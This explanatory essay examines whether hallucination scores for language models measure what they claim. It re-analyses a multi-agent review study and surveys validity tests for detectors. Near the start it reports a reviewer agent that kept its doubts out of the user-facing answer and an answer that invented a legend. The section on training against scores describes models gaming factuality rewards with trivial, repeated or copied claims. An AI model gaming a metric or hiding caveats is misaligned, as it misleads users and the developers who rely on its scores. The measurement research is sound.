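The correction reduces the improvement from 0.058 to 0.042. The references rating doubled in the second review, which improved the answer's score under the first formula but worsens it under the corrected one.

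The ratings can't be the counts that the definitions describe. The first answer is about 200 words long, so a density of 0.2 claims per 100 words would mean it contained less than half a claim. But it describes elven craftsmanship, texts left by extraterrestrials and discoveries that changed history. GPT-4o seems to have given each answer a rough rating, mostly between 0 and 1, for how factual or how fictional it sounded.

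The final answer keeps nearly all of this material. It begins "Legend speaks of the grand Library of Avencord", adds phrases such as "as speculated" and "according to conjecture", and describes the library as widely considered a myth. But a model made up the library for the experiment, so there is presumably no legend about it, and the phrases that improve the score are slightly misleading. A user could come away believing that people have been telling stories about Avencord for centuries.

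In another example, a question about the underwater kingdom of Feloria, the second agent, acting as a reviewer, warned the third that the claims lacked concrete scientific evidence. But it left this warning out of its answer to the user, which called the story "a fascinating tale woven through various sources of evidence and long-standing folklore".

### Percentages of a number near zero

The first version reported a 700% reduction for Avencord because the score moved by 0.0583, seven times the size of its starting value of −0.0083. For a prompt about telepathic dogs bred by the peoples of the North Sea, the reported reduction was only 33%, from −0.1250 to −0.1667. Gosmar and Dahl originally took this contrast as evidence that the reviews worked much better on some prompts than on others. Under the corrected formula, both answers improved by 0.042.

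The 2,737% reduction has the same cause. The published changes imply that the first agent's average was about −0.005 under the old formula and that the reviews lowered it by about 0.135. Under the corrected formula, the average starts at +0.0008 and falls by 0.131. The same calculation would now give a reduction of roughly 16,800%, even though the answers are the same and the improvement is slightly smaller.

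Percentage changes are only meaningful on a scale where zero means "none". On this scale, zero only means that claims and references balance disclaimers and framing. Celsius has the same problem, since a rise from 0.1° to 3° is an increase of 2,900% but doesn't make the day thirty times as warm.

Dividing by the number of agents causes a different problem. The final Avencord answer scores −0.033 because the chain had three agents. The same words would have scored −0.10 from a single agent and −0.01 from a chain of ten, although they contain the same amount of hallucination however many agents produced them. The divisor is harmless within one experiment, since it shrinks every score equally, but it makes scores from chains of different lengths impossible to compare.

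### What remains after the correction

The revised paper recalculates the totals from the same ratings and still shows an improvement, so the sign error didn't create the result. The average score falls from +0.001 for the first agent to −0.039 for the second and −0.131 for the third. The score fell on 302 of the 310 prompts, rose on 6 and stayed the same on 2. The average improvement is 1.93 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a very large effect by the usual conventions.

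The revision also breaks down the improvement between the first agent and the third. Disclaimers rose by 0.75 and framing by 0.83, while claim density fell by only 0.015. References rose by 0.020, a change for the worse that slightly outweighs the fall in claim density. Disclaimers and framing therefore account for the entire gain, so the large effect mainly shows that GPT-4o reliably adds disclaimers when told to.

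Gosmar and Dahl write in their revision that readers should interpret the lower score as stronger framing, not as a proportional reduction in hallucinated content. But the revision's discussion of the results still describes the lower scores as a reduction in hallucination.

### A second experiment

Gosmar and Dahl had already corrected the sign in a follow-up paper, which they revised in August 2026. That paper describes the Llama 3.1 experiment in which they also tested the Observability Score Ratio. Of the experiment's 310 new prompts, 217 were realistic questions about uncertain subjects, such as the side effects of emerging therapies, and 93 asked the model to expand on something invented, such as a 2017 Geneva Protocol that legalized predictive sentencing.

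The evaluator's instructions now included definitions and a scale from 0 to 1. Under these instructions, fewer grounding references were better, but in the formula, more were still better. The correction was based on this contradiction.

The average score improved by 0.020, or 6.1% of the range it can cover. The table compares how the components changed in the two experiments. The shares for the 2025 experiment, and those for references and disclaimers in the follow-up, are calculated from the published changes.

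| Component | Change, 2025 experiment | Share of gain | Change, follow-up | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim density | −0.015 | 1% | −0.006 | 2.6% |
| References | +0.020 | −1% | −0.024 | 10% |
| Disclaimers | +0.75 | 48% | +0.009 | 4% |
| Framing | +0.83 | 53% | +0.203 | 83.5% |

Disclaimers accounted for nearly half of the gain in the first experiment and almost none in the follow-up. The most likely explanation is that the agents had different instructions. In the first experiment, both reviewers had to label speculative content explicitly. In the follow-up, the first reviewer had to replace unsupported claims with cautious wording, and most of the prompts had no fiction to label.

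The second review supplied about 70% of the gain in the first experiment, where its instructions again required disclaimers. In the follow-up, where it had to produce clean text for the user, it added essentially nothing, and 97.7% of the gain came from the first review.

Claim density can stay flat even when answers lose claims. The final answers averaged 45 words, and the first agent's seem to have averaged about 308. At a constant density, that shortening would remove about 85% of the claims, true and false alike. A user would see far fewer inventions but also far less information, and the score captures neither change because it measures density.

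### The weight that reverses the result

The follow-up's total originally included the phrase-based Observability Score Ratio as a fifth component. It fell by 0.070 between the first agent and the third, which counts as a deterioration. The four other components improved by an average of 0.0605. If the fifth has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, the gain disappears when

(1 − w) × 0.0605 = w × 0.070

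This gives a weight of about 0.46, and Gosmar and Dahl report 0.463. At any higher weight, the same answers produce a score that makes the reviews look harmful. This never happened in practice because none of their published weightings exceeds 0.28, but the formula allows it.

Gosmar and Dahl have withdrawn their claim that valuing observability strengthened mitigation. They made it in earlier versions because the final score looked better when disclaimers, framing and the fifth component had more weight. But the formula subtracts those three components, so giving them more weight lowers the score almost regardless of what the answers contain.

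### Three annotators read 93 answers

For the 93 prompts about invented things, Gosmar and Dahl had three people read the final answers without seeing any scores. The annotators chose one of five labels:

- 0: says that the thing does not exist
- 1: says that it can't be verified
- 2: discusses the subject but is silent about the invented thing
- 3: treats it as real, with caution
- 4: treats it as real, without caution

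The word "reportedly" counted as caution, so an answer that presented the Geneva Protocol as a rumour would get a 3. The final text about Avencord would be hard to score under this rule, because it attributes most of its details to rumour but also mentions that many people think the library is a myth.

By the annotators' majority vote, 10 of the 93 answers (10.8%) still presented the invented thing as real. Another 56 denied it or said that it could not be verified, and 27 did not mention it. A sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5.9% to 18.7%. The annotators also disagreed about how many answers presented the invented thing as real, with one counting 6 and another 18. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.586, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

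Gosmar and Dahl noticed that changing one labelling rule would have raised agreement between the annotators to 0.683 and lowered the rate from 10.8% to 6.5%. They kept the original rule because they had found the change only by looking at where the annotators disagreed. That decision makes the 10.8% more credible, although the annotators were not fully independent of the authors. Nobody labelled the first agent's answers, so the figure can't be used to measure how much the reviews helped.

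The framing component did follow the human labels. It averaged 0.947 for answers that denied that the invented thing existed, 0.908 for those that called it unverifiable, 0.740 for those that were silent, and 0.495 for those that cautiously treated it as real. This is evidence that the component measures something a reader would notice.

The values are too high. An answer that presents something invented as real still gets about half the maximum score, slightly more than the first agent's average of 0.450 on the same prompts. Someone looking only at the average could therefore mistake these answers for a small improvement.

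### Replacing the judge

Llama 3.1 rated its own answers in the follow-up. Its standing instructions also gave an expected range for the observability ratio at each stage, with the highest for the first reviewer. These ranges could have influenced the other ratings, because the evaluation was not blind to which stage had written each answer.

Gosmar and Dahl rewrote the definitions without hinting at which direction was better. They then gave all 930 answers to Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, one at a time and without stage labels. The next table shows how each component changed between the first agent and the third. The last two columns are calculated from those changes, and a negative total means the reviews helped.

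| Judge | FCD | FGR | FDF | ECS | Total, corrected sign | Total, old sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, old instructions | −0.006 | −0.024 | +0.009 | +0.203 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | −0.126 | −0.207 | +0.068 | −0.028 | −0.031 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.181 | −0.427 | −0.004 | +0.005 | −0.051 | +0.020 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.099 | −0.282 | −0.037 | +0.002 | −0.029 | +0.018 |

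The sign of the references hardly matters with the original judge, but with the other three it determines whether the reviews count as helpful or harmful. The correction would therefore have changed the results much more if Gosmar and Dahl had used one of the other judges from the start.

The 83.5% share for framing also appears only in the original judge's ratings. In the three new sets of ratings, framing contributes almost nothing or makes the total slightly worse, and the drop in references accounts for 55% to 82% of the gain. All the ratings show claims and references becoming less dense, but by different amounts. For identical text, the fall in claim density ranges from 0.006 to 0.181, a factor of thirty.

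The framing averages hide a difference between the two groups of prompts. On the 93 invented things, framing rose by 0.378 according to the original judge, 0.274 according to Gemma and 0.200 according to Qwen. On the realistic questions, the original judge found a rise of 0.128, while Gemma and Qwen found falls of 0.111 and 0.082. The evidence that the reviews improved framing is therefore good for the invented things but poor for the realistic questions.

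The human labels helped show which judge to trust. Because a higher label means that the answer accepts the invention, a good framing measure should have a strong negative correlation with the labels. The original judge's Spearman correlation was −0.477, the weakest of the four. Llama with the new instructions reached −0.599, Qwen −0.627 and Gemma −0.772. Better instructions alone strengthened the correlation by 0.122 at no extra cost, and switching from Llama to Gemma strengthened it by another 0.173.

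Most of the difference came from answers that never mention the invented thing. The original judge gave them 0.740 for framing, while Gemma gave them 0.179 and Qwen 0.074. The lower scores seem right, since an answer can't clarify the status of something it doesn't mention.

### The score in a Berkeley study

Norman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used the score in 2025 and kept the original sign for references. They collected answers to 64 questions about voting rules and medical symptoms from a political consultant, a physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fine-tuned Llama model rated the answers. To calculate the score, the researchers subtracted references, disclaimers and framing from claim density, but did not divide by the number of agents.

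Disclaimers and framing were zero for every group, so the score depended only on claims and references. The last column and both totals for medicine are calculated from the published components.

| Answers | Claim density | References | Total, old sign | Total, corrected sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political consultant | 10.71 | 1.54 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, politics | 11.60 | 0.57 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
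| Physician | 14.93 | 0.00 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The political consultant scored clearly better than the model with the old sign, but is practically tied with it, and slightly behind, with the corrected one. The physician scores far worse than the model with either sign. Norman and colleagues blame the score for this, since they had chosen the experts' answers as their standard of truth.

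The corrected sign may not be better for these questions. A voter who asks about registration in Arizona benefits from a reference to the state's election office if it is accurate, whereas any historical records cited in an answer about Avencord must be invented. The value of a reference depends on whether the source exists and supports the claim, which a fixed sign can't reflect. Gosmar and Dahl justify the correction with prompts about invented things, but 70% of the prompts in their follow-up are realistic questions.

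The components also have very different scales in the two settings. The Berkeley claim densities run from about 5 to 15 per 100 words, roughly what actual counts would give, while the 2025 evaluator gave Avencord 0.2. Because the components are weighted equally, claim density dominates the Berkeley scores, while disclaimers and framing dominated the original ones.

### How far the framing defence holds

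Gosmar and Dahl defend the score by saying that it measures how an answer presents its content and was never a complete test of factual accuracy. That is reasonable for the original 310 prompts. There are no true facts about the Library of Avencord, so the most useful thing an answer can do is make clear that the library is imaginary, and a bedtime story about it does no harm if the reader knows it is invented.

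The defence is strongest for the framing component. Human labels support it on the follow-up's 93 invented subjects, and ratings by judges from other families also show that framing improved there. This support may not extend to the 2025 experiment, because that paper's definition counts phrases such as "purely fictional", whereas the follow-up's final definition is based on whether the answer addresses the status of the thing in question. "Lovelace never won the Copley Medal" would get nothing under the first definition and full marks under the second. The 2025 ratings also came from GPT-4o, and nobody has compared them with human labels.

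Including disclaimers in the score is harder to justify, although they supplied nearly half of the original gain. In the follow-up, Gemma's disclaimer ratings did not reliably correlate with the human labels (a correlation of 0.083), and Qwen gave all 93 answers the same value, so no correlation could be calculated. Claim density and references did no better. The test was narrow, since the annotators judged only whether an answer treated one invented thing as real, but there is no other human evidence for these components.

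The score also rewards framing even when it is inaccurate. If a reviewer called a correct account of Newton's work "purely fictional", the score would improve. The 2025 prompts could not reveal this problem because they all asked about something at least partly invented.

This evidence doesn't justify calling the total a hallucination score. The revised figures show almost no change in the density of claims presented as fact, yet a reader would reasonably take a large improvement in the score to mean that the models made fewer things up. "Framing score" would be a fair name for the disclaimer and framing components, but it wouldn't explain why the formula also penalizes a physician for answering a medical question with a high density of factual claims.

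## Testing whether a score measures hallucination

A score is valid to the degree that it measures what it is named for. Splitting a total into its components can show that the name is misleading, as it did for the Total Hallucination Score. Other faults can be found only by comparing the score with something outside it, such as expert labels, a different score or the mistakes people make after reading the answers.

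### Five ways to fail

Psychologists worked out most of these comparisons for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The table adapts them to hallucination scores.

| Kind of validity | What a good score does | A test that a bad score fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | It responds to every kind of hallucination in its definition. | Plant one error of each kind in correct answers and see whether the score worsens each time. |
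| Agreement with experts (criterion validity) | It rates answers as qualified people do. | Compare it with blind human labels on answers that played no part in its design. |
| Agreement with other measures (convergent validity) | It rises and falls with other measures of the same thing. | Score the same answers by a different method. |
| Independence (discriminant validity) | It does not merely follow length, style or general ability. | See whether a word count predicts the human labels equally well. |
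| Prediction (predictive validity) | Worse scores go with more mistakes by people who rely on the answers. | Let people act on the answers and count their mistakes. |

Coverage is the easiest to check, because it often takes only a careful reading of the formula. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that an expert would judge incoherent, incorrect or unverified. The Total Hallucination Score, which they used, has no component that measures coherence or checks whether a claim is correct, so it could not have covered their definition regardless of which answers they collected.

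The hardest test is whether a score predicts the mistakes people make after reading the answers. Norman and colleagues describe language models that gave voters the wrong dates for early voting. An evaluator could show people answers with good and bad scores, ask each person when they would go to vote, and count the wrong dates. If the score didn't predict those mistakes, it might still count false claims accurately, but it would be of little use to voters.

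### How often evaluators check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims. Most benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested.

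Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks that measure something similar, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4% is generous, since an article could qualify by arguing that its tasks resembled real work. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, so the share for hallucination scores alone could be higher or lower.

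### Labels that depend on length

Researchers who build hallucination detectors have often tested them against labels assigned by a program. The program compares each answer with a short reference answer and labels it a hallucination if the two share too few words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this labeling method affects the test results.

The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, then

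P = L / n

R = L / m

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule treats anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Riyadh" and a model replies "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Riyadh". P is 1/7 and R is 1, so the score is 0.25 and the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words scores below 0.3. A false answer can also pass. If the reference is "Dorothy Hodgkin in 1976", "Dorothy Hodgkin in 1967" scores 0.75.

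Three annotators labelled 200 answers that Mistral 7B gave to real search queries. ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o mini judge each flagged 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinations, compared with 73.6% of those the judge flagged. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in a random sample.

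The researchers then retested six detectors on three sets of questions, replacing the ROUGE-L labels with the judge's. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated words were according to the model. This detector's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to the search queries. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure, but dividing by the starting figure gives 31%. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

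The drop in performance was less widespread than that example suggests. All six detectors did worse on average for Mistral under the new labels, but for Llama 3.1 8B three did slightly better and three did worse.

Several detectors' scores correlated strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, which compares a model's internal activations across repeated answers, the correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers therefore tested length alone as a detector, using the average length of ten answers from each model to each question. For Mistral, this reached an average AUC of 0.713, better than every established detector except semantic entropy (0.732), which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama, it reached 0.721, well behind perplexity at 0.784.

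Answer length worked as a detector because wrong answers tended to be longer, even by the judge's labels. A detector that follows length can therefore be useful on short factual questions without measuring anything about an answer's content. Comparing answers of similar length tests for this. If a detector separates true answers from false ones when all of them have 20 to 30 words, it is measuring something besides length.

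The problem was clearest when the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding facts. On the search queries, the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, presumably because the longer answers scored below the ROUGE-L cut-off and became easier to predict.

### Scores that disagree with each other

If two scores measure the same thing, they should mostly agree. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods ranging from word overlap to a GPT-4 judge across four datasets and 37 models. Correlations between the methods were generally weak.

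Only GPT-4 agreed fairly consistently with human labels. Its F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 over five sets of answers, where random labels would have scored about 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets from one dialogue benchmark but 0.49 and 0.53 on two sets from another, so testing it only on the first benchmark would have wrongly suggested that it could be trusted on the second.

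High agreement can be just as misleading. On two datasets, a consistency checker and a measure of similarity in meaning were right about the same answers more than 80% of the time, but only because both labelled every answer a hallucination and most of them were hallucinations. Kulkarni and colleagues call this apparent success a mirage. Cohen's kappa would have exposed the problem because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

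Some disagreement between scores comes from different definitions of hallucination rather than detector errors. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. The similarity measure scored these refusals low because they look nothing like the source text, while GPT-4 and Critic scored them high because they contain no invented claims.

Two detectors with similar accuracy may not find the same errors. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five systems that judge whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, a much smaller open model, had average accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, with supported and unsupported claims given equal weight. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets, both models flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

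Their totals could also be wrong in opposite directions. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while another evaluator with the same accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When one unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. Depending on which evaluator they used, developers might conclude that the problem was nearly solved or that much work remained.

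Two scores may also agree because they share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a model judge and all others, sharing a judge predicted agreement strongly (0.526) and sharing a concept didn't predict it (−0.058).

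They did not study hallucination, but their warning probably applies to it too. If two hallucination scores both rely on model judges, their agreement may reflect biases the judges share. Comparing a judge's scores with human labels or with lookups in a package index would be more convincing.

Desai and colleagues also give a simple test for a misnamed score:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with the other concept − average |ρ| with its own concept

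Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between model rankings. A positive value means the score behaves more like the other concept. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. Someone could run the same test on a hallucination score, using refusal as the other concept. However, strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks, so a correlation with reasoning may only show that better models also hallucinate less.

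### Edits anyone can make

Comparing rankings takes many models, but a small team can learn a good deal about a score from one model by changing its answers in known ways and scoring them again.

| Edit | Invented example | What a valid score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a general disclaimer to a false answer | "Lovelace won the Copley Medal in 1844. Details may vary." | Stay the same, because the false claim is still there. |
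| Remove a needless hedge from a true answer | "Lovelace probably published her notes in 1843" becomes "Lovelace published her notes in 1843". | Stay the same. |
| Paraphrase the pushback | "There is no record that Lovelace won the medal" becomes "The medal never went to Lovelace". | Stay the same. |
| Double the length | Repeat every sentence. | Stay the same. |
| Correct the false claim | "Lovelace won the medal" becomes "Lovelace never won the medal". | Improve clearly. |

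The last edit is essential, because a score that gave every answer 0.5 would pass the other four.

How the score should respond to a disclaimer depends on the definition of hallucination. Under Norman and colleagues' definition, adding "she may have won the medal, but I can't confirm it" should improve the score. Adding "details may vary" should not, because it gives the reader no reason to doubt that she won the medal.

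Removing a hedge is harmless only when the evidence is firm. If historians disagreed about a date, deleting "probably" would make a fair statement overconfident, and a score meant to cover overconfidence should get worse. Phrase lists usually fail on the edit that paraphrases pushback.

Length needs the most care because an evaluator can double an answer in several ways. Repetition adds neither truth nor error, so it should not change the score. Plain factual precision stays the same because repetition doubles both the true and the false claims. F1@K can rise if the software doesn't remove duplicates. The cautious biography that scored 0.78 with K at 26 would score 0.95 if it were written out twice. If the evaluator adds new true claims instead, a rate should improve and a count of false claims should stay the same.

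Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran tests of this kind on six metrics for summaries. They compared how much each score changed when people minimally corrected a summary with how much it changed after harmless rewrites. QuestEval scores hardly changed after the corrections. Appending a random sentence from the source raised four of the other scores a lot, often as much as fixing the error did. Only GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and its scores mostly stayed the same after the other changes.

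They also looked for phrases that would raise the scores by themselves. Appending the sentence fragment "the document discusses" raised the scores of four metrics by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain comparable to that from a genuine correction. The gains from such phrases often exceeded the score difference between large models such as GPT-4 and much smaller ones, so a weak model that ended every summary with the phrase could outscore a strong one.

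The judge, GPT-4o mini, had a different weakness. When a source contradicted what the model had learned in training, it sometimes preferred a true summary that the source didn't support to a false summary that the source did support. This happened in about 3% of such cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. The rate is low, but it matters for fiction, recent news and any document that contains a mistake.

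Fifty answers are probably enough to reveal a serious fault. The evaluator can divide the average score change from each harmless edit by the average score change from a correction. A ratio near zero is good, and a ratio near one means that the edit changes the score as much as a correction does. A person should check the edited answers, because a language model can introduce new errors when paraphrasing.

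### When the score becomes the target

A fault that matters little when a score is used for measurement can become serious when the score is used for training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Jiang and colleagues showed how easily models can learn to inflate factual precision with trivial or repeated claims. They also cite earlier work in which training for factuality reduced completeness and relevance.

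To see why the balance is hard to find, suppose a model can answer a question in three ways and its developer measures detail as min(true claims / 20, 1).

| Answer | Claims | True claims | Precision | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Careful paragraph | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Long essay | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the reward is precision alone, the safe sentence scores highest. If it is precision plus *w* times detail, the paragraph scores highest only when *w* is between 0.25 and about 0.36. Below that range the model learns to give almost no detail, and above it the essay scores highest despite its nine false claims.

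Experiments have produced both outcomes. Rewards for avoiding errors led to the overly brief and one-word answers described at the start. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* weighted detail heavily, and its model made many more claims but won no more often against the original model.

A detail term also rewards padding as much as useful facts. In the example, an answer made up of twenty trivial truths would get full marks for both precision and detail, beating all three answers at any positive weight. Developers can counter this by adding a term for relevance or a filter such as Core, which gives obvious claims no credit. But if a model judge measures relevance, the trained model may learn to write answers that the judge scores highly even when they aren't relevant.

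Godbole and Jia also found that, for summaries and long answers, evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. The evaluators were also more likely to reject true claims that heavily paraphrased the source. A model trained against such an evaluator could score higher by copying its source almost word for word, even when it changed a name or a number.

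The score used in training shouldn't also be the evidence that training worked. Developers need a second measure with different weaknesses, preferably one that includes comparisons of whole answers by people who don't know which model wrote them. If the training score keeps rising while the second measure stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the score.

### Where a cheap score is enough

An imperfect score can show whether a system is improving, provided the score's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the true hallucination rate falls from 20% to 15%, the share of answers flagged falls from 24% to 20.5%. Both flagged shares are too high, and the 3.5-point drop understates the true 5-point drop, but the score correctly shows an improvement.

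The comparison is unreliable if the new version writes differently. Suppose the true rate stays at 20%, but the model now copies more from its sources and the detector finds only half of the hallucinations. The flagged share drops to 18%, which overstates the improvement. So besides keeping the prompts and detector fixed, someone has to label a fresh sample whenever the length or style of the model's output changes noticeably.

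The sample must also be large enough. With 200 answers from each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3.5 points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 3.5 points takes about 1,100 answers from each version, though usually fewer if both versions answer the same prompts.

Human labels can also make the totals more accurate. Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-7B on the labelled answers of one system and tested it on answers from five others. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated error rates and those based on human labels.

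| Type of answer | No adjustment | Cut-off tuned to match the human error rate | Correction using known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 26.9 |

Moving the cut-off helped every time. The algebraic correction, which works well in theory when the error rates are exact, made three of the four estimates worse. It did especially badly when the labelled answers came from the system with the fewest errors, because those answers contained too few unsupported claims to show how the detector handles such claims. Labels from a system that makes many errors are more useful for calibration.

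Automatic scores are safer to rely on for large differences between systems than for small ones. On datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-7B misjudged 20%, either finding a significant difference where people found none or missing one that people found. But none of the five evaluators significantly favoured a system that people had found significantly worse.

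A score can meet an even lower standard when it only screens answers for human review, because a person makes the final decision. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 170 answers, including 80 of the hallucinated ones. Reviewers read about a sixth of the answers but miss 20 hallucinations, which may be acceptable for film trivia but not for drug doses. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.
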